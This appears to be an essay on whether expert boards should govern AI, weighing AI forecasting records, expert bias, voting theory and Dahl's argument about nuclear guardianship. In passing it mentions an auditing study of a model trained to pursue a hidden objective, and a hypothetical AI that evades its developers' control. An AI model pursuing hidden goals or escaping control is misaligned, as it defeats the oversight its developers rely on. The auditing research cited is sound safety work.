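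Another forecast from the 2026 panel also looks low, and it uses a measure with less of this problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a system's success rate falls below 80 per cent. In the Institute's April and May survey, the median expert expected the figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

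People who expected fast progress deserve some credit for this, but their forecasts need to be scored too. The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans within about three years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the group's timelines have become slightly shorter and that it feels somewhat more confident in them because its model has improved. One of its main forecasts is the date of an "Automated Coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. However confident the group is in its model, this forecast can be scored only when such a system appears or fails to appear on time.

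### A catastrophe that leaves no record

Goldman's method works for eclipses because people can eventually see whether the predicted eclipse happens. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit the experts who predicted it. If it does not, survival will be only weak evidence of who was right. Suppose an observer starts with equal confidence in the tournament's AI experts, who put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and its superforecasters, who put it at 0.38 per cent. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, the experts will have given that outcome a probability of 97 per cent and the superforecasters 99.62 per cent, so the observer's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50 per cent to about 51.

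Bolder forecasts are easier to test. If one forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of extinction within three years and another gives 0.1 per cent, an observer who starts out undecided between them should be about 77 per cent confident in the sceptic after three years without extinction. But the estimate attributed to Williams assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown, so if governments do regulate, his supporters can fairly say that it was never tested. A treaty board could make the same defence, because humanity would survive whether its ban had worked or had been unnecessary.

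Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe existential risk as a domain with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Estimates made without feedback may not mean much. When the Institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, such as one in a million, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. An Institute employee replied to a comment on this result that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, since they have more considered views or more practice with probabilities, but nobody knew by how much.

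The Institute tried to make up for the lack of feedback by rewarding participants who best predicted what the others would say. The fifth of each group who did this best gave lower estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, at 0.088 per cent among 16 superforecasters and 0.24 per cent among five AI experts. If people who are good at predicting others' answers are also good at predicting the distant future, this result favours the sceptics. But Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, with whom they had often discussed forecasts before. That advantage does not show that they are better at forecasting AI risk.

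### Could better tests help?

Some forecasters hope to replace one unanswerable question about AI risk with many answerable ones. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions intended to be informative about AI risk. For example, a worried researcher and a sceptic might agree that the sceptic should become much more worried if an AI system deliberately evaded its developers' control by 2028. Outsiders would then learn something from whether that happened.

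This is a good way to find out who understands how AI is developing, as long as each side commits itself in advance. It works less well if the two sides disagree about what the evidence would mean, as they might here. A sceptic could accept that a system had evaded control, but point out that its developers stopped it within a day and see no reason to expect extinction. In the tournament, short-range accuracy also did not correlate with long-range views, so the side that wins many small bets may not be right about extinction.

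Governments could also test narrower skills directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. A minister who knew nothing about AI could understand that result, because the researchers knew the answer, having planted the flaw. If a treaty board needed members who could evaluate models, governments could give every candidate several models with planted flaws and appoint those who found the most.

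Goldman argues that once novices know from results that certain people are experts, those people can train others and judge untested candidates. In this way, a government could build a group of model evaluators whose competence did not depend on belonging to any movement. It would still have to check that the tests were hard enough, and repeat them as AI changed.

Defenders of expert rule can also reply that voters face the same identification problem. Voters have to choose between politicians who listen to different scientists, so if novices cannot recognise experts on AI, elections will not reliably put the right people in charge either. This is a fair answer to anyone who compares a real board with an imaginary electorate that judges expertise very well, but it shows only that the two arrangements share a weakness. Voters can trust different experts, and they can change their minds at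 the next election. A government that picked the wrong experts for a board whose mandate needed unanimity to amend might have to live with the choice for decades.

### What outsiders can check

How much the identification problem matters depends on the question that the board has to answer.

| Question | How outsiders could learn who was right | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model help beginners with dangerous biology? | Run a trial with harmless organisms, in which only some beginners have the model | Months |
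| Can this evaluator find a model's hidden faults? | Plant faults and count how many she finds | Weeks |
| When will AI reach a given score on a test? | Wait for the date, with help from people who understand the test | Months or years |
| Will AI systems do most AI research by 2030? | Agree in advance on what counts, then look | Years |
| Will a method that controls today's models also control a superintelligence? | Build one, which may be too late | Unknown |
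| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | Survival shows little and extinction leaves nobody to learn from it | No useful date |

Viehoff objects that the public cannot recognise the right experts. This objection would be much weaker if a board decided only whether finished models helped beginners with dangerous biology, because its members could be people whose skill outsiders had verified. But the treaty's board would also rule on requests to train models larger than any that existed. Tests on current models would inform those decisions but not settle them, because a larger model might have abilities that no evaluator had seen.

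Two candidates for the board might both find every fault planted in the test models and have equally good records on short-range forecasts, yet disagree about the chance that a training run ten times larger than any before would cause a catastrophe. If one puts it at one in a thousand and the other at one in five, the first would probably approve the drug company's request and the second would almost certainly refuse it. A minister could not tell from their records which of them is right, and she would have to choose between them before anyone had asked how much risk is acceptable.

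## Does it matter that AI safety experts are an unrepresentative group?

Two candidates for the technical board who disagree about the chance of catastrophe might still have studied at the same few universities, worked in the same few cities and lived on grants from the same donors. The demographic objection to epistocracy is that such similarities matter. In one version, giving more power to a group in which some kinds of people are scarce is unfair to those people, however well the group decides. In the other, the group's members share biases that make their decisions worse, which cancels some or all of the benefit of their knowing more.

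### Who the experts are

Much of AI safety grew out of the study of existential risk, meaning threats that could cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, criticised their own field. They reported that most of it was in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area.

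A few people who had made fortunes in technology paid for much of the work. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and the technology millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Cambridge centre. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk. Cremer and Kemp add that such donors often hold advisory positions as well.

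The field probably depends less on a handful of donors than it did. The Oxford institute closed in 2024, governments now pay for their own AI security institutes, and many safety researchers work for AI companies. But company staff are not representative of humanity either. The EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs among effective altruists, found in 2022 that about two thirds of respondents were men and about three quarters were white. This is only a rough guide to who works on AI safety, because many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare instead.

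AI experts also differ from the public in their opinions. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Among the experts, 63 per cent of the men expected this but only 36 per cent of the women. More than half of both the experts and the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

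Pew's experts work on AI in general. A board recruited from them would probably be more hopeful than the public, while a board recruited from people who work on preventing catastrophe would probably be more fearful than Pew's experts. The board's outlook could therefore depend on which group the government recruited from.

The experts may be more hopeful because they know more, so a difference of opinion doesn't prove bias. But knowledge doesn't easily explain a gap of 27 percentage points between men and women who present at the same kind of conference. Perhaps the women tend to work on different parts of AI and so know different things. If not, something besides knowledge is influencing the men, the women or both.

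### Unfair whatever the results

*Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* reports that White Americans score higher than Black and Hispanic Americans on surveys of political knowledge, and men higher than women, partly because of unequal access to the schools and workplaces where people might learn about politics. A voting exam would therefore take votes mainly from people who are already disadvantaged, which is the basis of the complaint about fairness. Brennan accepts that an exam would have this effect.

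A defender of epistocracy can answer that the unequal schooling is the injustice, and that whether competent people should rule is a separate question. Perhaps the exam could be temporary while schools improved. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* replies with an argument that opponents of educational qualifications for voting made in the United States after the abolition of slavery. A state that wanted to keep formerly enslaved people from voting could simply neglect to educate them. This could happen even if the people in power weren't especially selfish, because dismantling an unfair arrangement takes far more effort than leaving it alone.

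An AI treaty could keep the experts on its board unrepresentative. Most people with experience of training the largest models work for a few companies, mainly in the United States and China. If the treaty let only licensed projects train such models, no one could get that experience anywhere else. If a seat on the board required that experience, an able engineer in Nairobi could not qualify, and the governments whose citizens held the seats would have little reason to change the rule.

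The complaint that experts are unrepresentative is in one respect weaker for AI than for elections, since a worldwide board would not take away anybody's vote. People outside the favoured countries could still object to how governments filled the seats. Reserving seats by region, as the United Nations did to balance its scientific panel on AI, would meet part of that objection. But governments might then have to pass over somebody who understood the danger better. Anyone who values fairness for its own sake should be willing to accept some loss of expertise, though probably not an unlimited one.

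### Correcting the sample

Estlund develops the other version, that an unrepresentative group may decide worse. He grants that education helps people to rule wisely. But if the people who sought education happened to be more racist than others, and stayed so after they graduated, their racism might cancel the benefit of what they had learned. Under his general acceptability requirement, Estlund doesn't have to show that anything like this is true, only that a person could believe it without being crazy or vicious.

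The obvious remedy is for governments to pick, from among the educated, a smaller group that matches the population in race, class and gender. Estlund imagines a doubter who then points out that nobody has corrected for religion. Researchers could check whether some religions were over-represented and adjust the group again, then do the same for sexual orientation.

Next the doubter alleges that the corrected group still contains too many racists or sexists. In practice nobody could test this, since people don't report such things reliably. Estlund calls this kind of bias "latent". Finally, the doubter says only that some unnamed feature that damages judgement might go along with education. Estlund calls this kind of feature "conjectural". His example is that educated people might, for complicated reasons, be more sexually frustrated than others, and so rule with an irrational puritanism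 that nobody had thought to look for.

Estlund tests these ideas by imagining a new literacy rule for voting. Officials would draw a sample of literate people that matched the population in race, class and gender, and give each of them twice the voting power of everybody else. He still finds the scheme objectionable. Given how privileged groups have ruled in the past, he thinks it reasonable to worry about unnoticed sampling errors, and under his requirement one reasonable objection is enough to rule the scheme out.

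Mulligan's *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason* describes two ways in which useful knowledge could come with bias. People learn about international finance by working on Wall Street, and the work might make them care less about social justice. Or people who want such jobs might have cared less to begin with. Both could happen in AI. Researchers learn how the largest models behave by working for companies whose shares they may own, and people who apply to those companies may already be unusually keen to see such models built.

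Pew found that 56 per cent of its experts expected a positive effect from AI, compared with 17 per cent of the public. On a panel with equal numbers of Pew's male and female experts, the figure would be about 49.5 per cent, which would close about 6.5 points of the 39-point gap. Correcting for many characteristics at once is also hard with few seats. Two genders, five regions of the world and two levels of family wealth make 20 combinations, and the technical board has 15 members. A government could correct for the one or two differences that seemed most likely to affect decisions, but it would have to choose which ones.

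### How choosing the competent can choose the biased

Latent and conjectural biases are easy to allege and almost impossible to disprove. In *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, Ingham and Wiens give the demographic objection a stronger basis by asking why some people become competent.

Ingham and Wiens compare political knowledge to statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher average risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people whose risk was high to begin with. Similarly, knowledge may make each person more likely to vote for the better option, even if knowledgeable people as a group are no more likely to do so than others. Epistocrats usually start from the claim that knowledge improves a person's vote and assume that knowledgeable people vote better than others. Ingham and Wiens call this inference a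 non sequitur, and point out that the same factors that lead people to become knowledgeable may also affect how they vote.

One such factor is motive. If voters have as little incentive to learn as Brennan says, it is odd that anyone studies the candidates. Ingham and Wiens suggest that many who do are partisans, who enjoy finding evidence for what they already believe and want facts to use in arguments. Apathetic people might be more open to evidence, but they have no reason to look for it. An exam on the candidates' policies would then select partisans.

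Their example fits AI closely, because most people who spend years studying whether AI will kill everyone have strong feelings about it. Suppose that studying AI risk raises people's accuracy in judging claims about it from 60 to 75 per cent if they have no strong views, and from 40 to 55 per cent if they do. If only people with strong views study the subject, the experts will be right 55 per cent of the time and the uninformed majority 60 per cent, even though study would help everyone by the same amount. These numbers are invented, and real experts may do much better. The example shows only that evidence that study helps is not by itself evidence that the people who have studied judge better than the rest.

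Ingham and Wiens also distinguish biases that worsen a person's judgement regardless of what the right answer is from biases that point the wrong way in a particular case. Fear of AI could be either kind. It might lead somebody to read carelessly, which would hurt her judgement on every question. Or it might push her towards answering "dangerous", which would make her right more often if most large training runs are dangerous and wrong more often if most are safe. In the second case, nobody can tell whether her fear is a handicap without already knowing how dangerous the training runs are. The same is true of enthusiasm about AI.

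Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has given a good reason to expect epistocracy to be better than democracy, and that without such a reason it isn't worth serious consideration as a practical proposal. This is more modest than claiming that epistocracy would be worse, but they are surer of it than Estlund is of his objection. Estlund says only that a reasonable person could hold his objection, whereas Ingham and Wiens say that any reader ought to accept theirs.

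An objection to unrepresentative experts goes too far if it also rules out leaving bridge design to engineers. Ingham and Wiens reply that selection bias is a problem only if the experts differ from other people in ways that also make their decisions worse. Engineers may be mostly men from comfortable families, but that has little effect on which of two designs they think will stand up. A financial interest in one of the designs could affect their judgment, so governments can require engineers to declare it or keep them off the panel that chooses.

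Like the identification problem, the objection therefore counts much less against a board that only tests finished models than against one that rules on unprecedented training runs. Testing a finished model is fairly similar to judging a bridge, whereas members' temperaments have more room to affect a ruling on an unprecedented run.

Brennan's proposed way around the problem is Government by Simulated Oracle. Officials would survey people's political preferences, backgrounds and knowledge, then estimate what the public would want if everybody got full marks on the test. In theory, the same method could work for AI. But Ingham and Wiens object that the calculation removes only the differences that officials measure. Among people of the same race, class and gender, some still learn much more than others, and whatever leads them to learn more, such as ambition or the wish to win arguments, may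 also shape their opinions.

Choosing people by lottery avoids this selection bias. The political theorist Claudio López-Guerra proposed choosing citizens by lot, training them, and letting only them vote, so that they would differ from everyone else only in what the training had taught them. Brennan would add an exam at the end, but Ingham and Wiens think this would bring the bias back, because partisans would try harder to pass. Governments could choose some of an AI board's members by lot from a large pool of engineers and then train them. These members would start with less experience than the leading specialists, and a slanted course could bias them all, but nobody could say that they had joined the board out of fear of AI or enthusiasm for it.

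### Five experts, a hundred and one others

The argument so far has been about how good each person's judgement is, but a board decides as a group. Aristotle thought that many ordinary people together might judge better than a few excellent ones, just as a dinner many people contribute to can be better than one provided by a single person. Estlund builds on this to argue that even if the wise few are wiser than any other group of the same size, a larger group that includes them might be wiser still. The top scorer on a test would probably do better with help from the next few, although adding them lowers the average. Aristotle allowed for one exception, a person so far above everybody else that consulting the others would gain nothing.

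The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved a related result about majority voting. Suppose a group chooses between two options, one of which is right, and each member is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

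If five experts are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or about 94 per cent. The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five of them are right, and the multipliers 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or which four. If the experts share all their errors, the majority is right only 80 per cent of the time, the same as one expert.

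| Group | Each member is right | How their errors are related | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 experts | 80% | Independent | 94% |
| 5 experts | 80% | All shared | 80% |
| 101 laypeople | 60% | Independent | 98% |
| 101 laypeople | 45% | Independent | 16% |
| 101 laypeople | 60% on average | The same false story misleads them on a quarter of the questions | 75% |
| The 5 experts who share all errors, and 20 other people | 80% and 65% | The other 20 are independent | 92% |

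The 101 laypeople who are right 60 per cent of the time beat the five experts even when the experts' errors are independent. In Mulligan's example, a crowd of more than 2,633 people, each with a 52 per cent chance of being right, would outdo a despot with a 98 per cent chance. But if each layperson is right 45 per cent of the time, a bigger crowd is more likely to reach the wrong answer.

Independence matters as much as competence. In the fifth row, each layperson is right 70 per cent of the time on most questions and 30 per cent of the time on the quarter where a false story has spread, which averages 60 per cent. The majority is almost always right on the first kind of question and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right 75 per cent of the time, instead of the 98 per cent it would reach if laypeople's errors were independent. Mulligan gives two further reasons to doubt that real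 electorates meet Condorcet's conditions. Voters may be right less than half of the time on political questions, and each of them may learn less as the electorate grows and a single vote counts for less.

The last row illustrates Aristotle's point, though with votes instead of shared contributions. The 20 extra people lower the group's average accuracy from 80 per cent to 68, yet the majority's accuracy rises from 80 per cent to about 92 because they don't make the experts' mistakes. If the 20 were right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority's accuracy would fall to about 61 per cent. Outsiders therefore help only if they make different mistakes from the experts and are reasonably good at the question. Doubling the panel with more members of the same research community would not help much, however clever they were.

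Aristotle's point doesn't show that everyone on the panel should have an equal vote. Estlund notes that the wise could listen to a wide public discussion and then vote among themselves. That would work if the experts changed their minds when outsiders gave them good reasons. But in a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters argued for months, and neither group changed the other's views much.

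### Would the public be less biased?

Like Lippert-Rasmussen, Mulligan thinks the demographic objection fails because it applies just as well to democracy. His version of the rule, the "viability constraint", is that a sound objection cannot rule out every plausible form of government. He then constructs the matching objection to democracy, that an electorate's biases may outweigh the wisdom of its numbers.

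Mulligan draws partly on Caplan, who argues that voters underestimate the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and are too pessimistic about the economy. Mulligan also cites studies finding that racism cost Barack Obama votes in the 2008 presidential election. He argues that if vague suspicions are enough to disqualify rule by the educated, specific evidence like this must be enough to disqualify rule by everyone.

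Estlund anticipated something like this, arguing that equal voting is the default and that only those who want to give some people permanent power over others have to meet the extra burden of justification. Mulligan answers that if power needs justifying, the default should be no government at all. He adds that Americans already live under rules made by unelected agency officials. But Estlund never claimed that equal votes lead to wiser decisions. By his own argument, the special insight of rural voters or victims of injustice does not justify giving them extra weight, since some unnoticed failing might come with it.

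Mulligan has the stronger argument about conjectural biases. He thinks a reasonable objection needs some evidence, even if weak. Otherwise one could argue that because democracies have always wrongly excluded somebody, they are probably doing so now, and so no democracy is legitimate. He calls this a bad argument but says Estlund's standard would allow it. He admits he cannot say exactly what a better standard would be.

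His reply has less effect on Ingham and Wiens, who claim only that there is no reason to expect an epistocracy to do better, and can accept that there is no reason to expect a democracy to do better either. But their scepticism applies in both directions. Somebody who wanted voters to elect central bankers, on the ground that a wider electorate would lead to better interest rates, would also have to show that the new voters' biases wouldn't cancel the benefit. The economist Garett Jones argues in *10% Less Democracy* (2020) that independent central banks have done better than politically controlled ones, so the evidence might well favour the experts there. A century ago the same scepticism would have counted against giving women the vote, if the only argument had been that it would improve decisions. But its supporters had a better argument, which was that excluding women was unjust.

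This kind of scepticism tends to protect whatever arrangement already exists, because any change needs evidence that nobody has yet. That would be an odd result for AI, where executives and a few governments now make most of the important decisions and are no more representative of humanity than safety researchers are. A government therefore has to compare one unrepresentative group with another, and it needs evidence about each group's biases.

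### A narrow set of values

Cremer and Kemp allege that the study of existential risk is biased towards what they call the techno-utopian approach. They say this approach has dominated the field and combines three beliefs. Total utilitarianism holds that people should bring about as much well-being as possible, including by creating more happy people. Transhumanism holds that it would be valuable to turn humans into beings with longer and richer lives. Strong longtermism holds that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

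Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all three. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Nobody had measured how many members of the public would agree with them.

These beliefs can affect what counts as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would qualify, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. They think most people would find that strange. A board that shared Bostrom's view might approve a risky project because it feared stagnation, while a board that didn't might refuse it, even if both agreed on every technical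 fact.

Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view isn't necessarily wrong. They anticipate the objection that people in the field are only scholars. They answer that the field's ideas had already reached the British prime minister and a report by the UN Secretary-General, and that think tanks carried its advice into government. That objection wouldn't apply to a treaty board, whose members would have power of their own.

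A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, freedomandutility (2021), argued in *Technocracy vs populism* that effective altruists had been favouring expert decisions without thinking carefully about it. The writer said that following public opinion brings in a wider range of moral views, which is useful when people are unsure which view is right, and makes it harder for experts to serve themselves, but that the public is more often mistaken. In reply, a forum member called Taymon cited a poll in which nearly 70 per cent of Americans wanted aggressive action on climate change but only a third would pay 100 dollars a year in extra tax for it. Taymon also argued that reformers such as William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament against the slave trade, had often been right when most people were wrong.

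In another reply to freedomandutility, somebody who had worked at a policy think tank thought that experts who lobby governments mostly displace other experts, and have little effect on how much weight politicians give to public opinion. This persuaded freedomandutility that the question mattered less than the post had claimed. The argument is a good defence of experts advising governments, but it doesn't justify a board whose decisions bind them.

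Taymon also pointed to a harm that distrust can cause. According to Yudkowsky, the AI company DeepMind once had such a large lead that safety-minded researchers could have gathered around it, but Elon Musk did not trust its chief executive with that much power and started a race by helping to found OpenAI as a rival. Others tell the story differently, and a single leading company might not have stayed careful. Still, if half the world's governments rejected a board as unrepresentative and set up their own, the result could be more dangerous than one biased board.

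Some of Cremer and Kemp's evidence is also out of date. In 2021 they complained that the field favored research on making powerful AI safe over delaying or stopping it. Since then, MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt the most advanced training, and Hinton and Bengio have signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. A ban meant to prevent extinction also doesn't depend much on techno-utopian values. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that people with very different values agree that extinction would be terrible, if only because of the suffering involved, and disagree much more about which futures are worth protecting. The field's narrowness therefore matters most when a board decides which systems to allow and for whose benefit.

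An unrepresentative board could also miss things because its members would rather not know them. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* describes an experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang in which one person chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. When people could see both payments, they tended to give up a little so that the stranger would get much more. When the stranger's payment was hidden, more of them took the larger sum for themselves, and most of those who did never clicked the free button that would have revealed it. A competence exam would not detect this habit, since people can know a fact and still avoid thinking about it.

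The paper's remedy is to make sure that decision-makers hear from the people whose interests are at stake, even if others can sometimes judge those interests better. The man with a rare disease who wants to use the biology model that the board has closed to the public may know little about AI and may be wrong about how dangerous the model is. But he knows how long he has waited for a treatment and which alternatives he has tried, and fifteen healthy specialists might not think to ask about either.

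## Can experts on AI risk also decide how much risk is acceptable?

Suppose governments have found the best judges of AI risk and balanced the technical board as well as anyone could, and that all fifteen members agree a proposed training run has a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. They still have to decide whether the medicines it might produce are worth that chance, and their knowledge of AI does not settle that question.

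### Dahl on nuclear guardians

In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Santiago while Chile was under military rule, the American political scientist Robert Dahl (1985) tested the idea of expert rule on nuclear weapons policy. Probably no policy supported the idea better, since few subjects are as complex and none could harm so many people. Dahl called rule by a specially qualified minority guardianship. Guardians would need technical knowledge of how to achieve the public good, moral knowledge of what the public good is, and virtue, meaning the ability and the will to pursue it.

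Dahl began with moral questions, many of which the US Catholic bishops had raised in a 1983 pastoral letter. The bishops could imagine no situation in which starting a nuclear war would be justified. Dahl asked whether it is also wrong to risk one. Deterrence depends on that risk, because each side tries to prevent a nuclear war by convincing the other that it would fight one. Some opponents of deterrence thought that no such risk was acceptable and that the United States should disarm whatever the Soviet Union did. Defenders replied that disarming alone might itself cause a war, or lead to permanent Soviet domination. The dispute depends partly on predictions of Soviet behaviour, but also on views about how domination compares with war and how much risk of war it is right to accept to avoid domination.

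Choosing targets raised the same difficulty. Planners could aim at military bases, command centres, industry or cities, but Dahl thought these distinctions largely artificial. In the German defence ministry's 1962 war games, planners chose only military targets, and the theoretical death toll was still 10 to 15 million. The most important Soviet command centre was Moscow. So anyone who drew up a target list was deciding how many civilians it was permissible to kill. Deciding whether to retaliate was no easier. The bishops held that if Soviet missiles had already destroyed American cities, it would be wrong to destroy Soviet cities in return, though many people's first instinct would be to do it.

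Dahl also asked when, if ever, it would be right to surrender, and said that fear and taboo made the subject almost impossible to discuss. The answer depends partly on whether a nuclear war could be kept small once it started. It also depends on how many deaths would be worse than life under a foreign dictatorship, and a weapons physicist has no special knowledge of that.

Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made nuclear policy were especially competent on such questions. Their specialisation might even have dulled their moral sense, and some might have avoided the questions because they found them too disturbing. Defenders of guardianship might propose training guardians who understand ethics as well as missiles, but Dahl doubted this would work. People usually acquire deep knowledge of one subject by neglecting others, and he knew of no discipline that combined the moral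 and technical understanding that policy requires. He proposed that anyone who claimed otherwise should set out their policies in a dozen different fields and have specialists in each field examine them.

Technical advice also rests on untested assumptions about matters such as how often things go wrong. Ordinary people tend to believe that whatever can go wrong will, and Dahl thinks experience supports this belief about as well as it supports many findings in social science. Some critics of American weapons planning relied on this kind of common sense and predicted the Soviet response better than the planners did.

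Dahl's remaining objections concerned virtue and freedom. Officials in a democracy hold delegated power, but guardians would hold power permanently, and the people could take it back only by revolution. He expected such power to corrupt its holders and to encourage their subordinates to distort the information they passed on. Even ideal guardians would deprive everybody else of a share in making the laws they lived under, and of the chance to develop their moral capacities by making public decisions and learning from their mistakes.

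That last point is weak when a mistake could cause human extinction. The rest of the argument applies well to AI, with some adjustment. Many AI safety researchers have thought for years about the ethics of extinction, but Cremer and Kemp complain that the people who have thought about it most share an unusual set of values. Dahl also claims more than he needs to. The argument holds even if Estlund is right that some citizens judge moral questions better than others, as long as expertise in AI doesn't indicate who those citizens are.

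The argument gives no reason to think that ministers are wiser about morality than the board, and it does not weaken the board's advantage on factual questions. How much the board should decide therefore depends on how much of each decision is factual.

### Sorting the decisions in a settlement

| Decision | What specialists could find out | What is left to judge | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
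| Did a developer exceed the training cap? | How many operations the run used | Almost nothing | Factual |
| Where should the cap be? | Which abilities are likely at each scale, and how easily developers could cheat | How much danger to accept, and how much useful research to give up | Mixed |
| Should a drug company get an exception? | The chance of a useful drug and the chance of disaster | Whether the patients' gain justifies the risk to everybody else | Mixed |
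| Who should share the benefits of licensed systems? | What each scheme would cost and whom it would reach | Whether need, investment or exposure to the risk creates the stronger claim | Mainly moral |
| When should a pause end? | How well methods of controlling AI work | How reliable they must be before anyone may depend on them | Mixed |

The word "safe" can make a partly moral question sound purely technical. MIRI's draft treaty would let the technical body pause a training run until it judged that continuing was safe. No large run is free of risk, so whoever calls one safe has also decided how much risk is tolerable. Two members might agree that the risk was one in a thousand and still vote in opposite ways, because one would accept a risk of one in a hundred and the other only one in ten thousand.

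Values can affect even the factual findings. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists accept a hypothesis when the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In a hypothetical trial, 40 beginners attempt a laboratory procedure with an AI model's help and 40 without it. Six succeed with the model and three without. If the model were useless, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time. A scientist writing a journal article would probably report no clear effect, while a board that feared an epidemic might treat the same result as a warning, and neither would be making an error about the data.

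The table therefore supports a division of labour in which the public or its representatives choose the goals and limits, and specialists work out whether a given system stays within those limits. This division is easier to maintain when the probabilities are known. Dahl noted that in nuclear policy they were usually unknown, so even experts had to rely on impressions and intuitions, some of them moral.

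### Why expertise runs out when outcomes are uncertain

Dahl borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An unusual flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The expected number of survivors is the same for both, and most people choose the certain rescue. But when researchers describe the same programmes by their death tolls, as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600, most people prefer the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

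One argument for letting experts decide is that the public perceives risk badly. *The ‘Better Argument’ in Legitimate Risk Governance*, a chapter on disaster policy, rejects this, arguing that public deliberation can reduce the influence of distorted perceptions while leaving the decision to citizens. The flu results show that sophistication doesn't protect people from at least one such distortion.

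Even perfectly consistent people can disagree. Dahl imagined a choice between two nuclear strategies. The first has a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war came it would kill virtually every American. The second makes war much more likely, but a war would kill only about a quarter of them. If, to use invented figures, the chance of war were 10 per cent under the first strategy and 40 per cent under the second, expected deaths would be about a tenth of the population either way (0.1 × 1 and 0.4 × 0.25). The choice would then depend on whether it is more important to avoid war or to make sure that the nation survives one, and Dahl thought that there could be no expert answer to that question.

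### A ten-year delay

Deciding how long to wait, the central question in a safety-led settlement, raises the same difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that building very advanced AI now would carry a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year delay would cut the chance to 2 per cent. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 0.03 × 8 billion, or 240 million, expected lives.

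But earlier AI might also have saved lives by speeding up medicine. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during the ten-year delay. If earlier AI would have prevented 40 per cent of those deaths, the delay would lose 240 million lives, as many as it would save. If it would have prevented 10 per cent, the delay would save 180 million more lives than it lost.

Forty per cent is a lot because new treatments take time to test and distribute. If AI prevented no deaths in its first five years, it would have to prevent 80 per cent of those in the next five to reach the same total. The answer also depends heavily on the estimate of the danger. The table varies that estimate and, except in the second row, keeps the invented assumption that delay removes three fifths of the risk. The last two rows use the median estimates of extinction risk by 2100 from the 2022 forecasting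 tournament, although the forecasters were not judging a single decision like this one.

| Risk without delay | Risk after delay | Expected lives saved by waiting | Share of deaths that earlier AI must prevent to match that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 240 million | 40% |
| 5% | 4% | 80 million | 13% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 1.2% | 144 million | 24% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.15% | 18 million | 3% |

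All of these inputs are factual: the chance of extinction now, the chance after ten years, the number of people who will die and the share of them AI could save. Only the number of deaths is well established. Specialists should be able to estimate the others better than a minister could, which is a good reason to ask them. But someone who knew every figure exactly would still have to make several moral choices before reaching a decision.

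One question is whether to count people who do not yet exist. If 100 billion people would be born provided humanity survives, cutting the risk by 3 percentage points would save another 3 billion expected lives, and no medical benefit within ten years could outweigh that. But some philosophers deny that a person who is never born has lost anything. On their view, extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, but the cut would save only the original 240 million expected lives.

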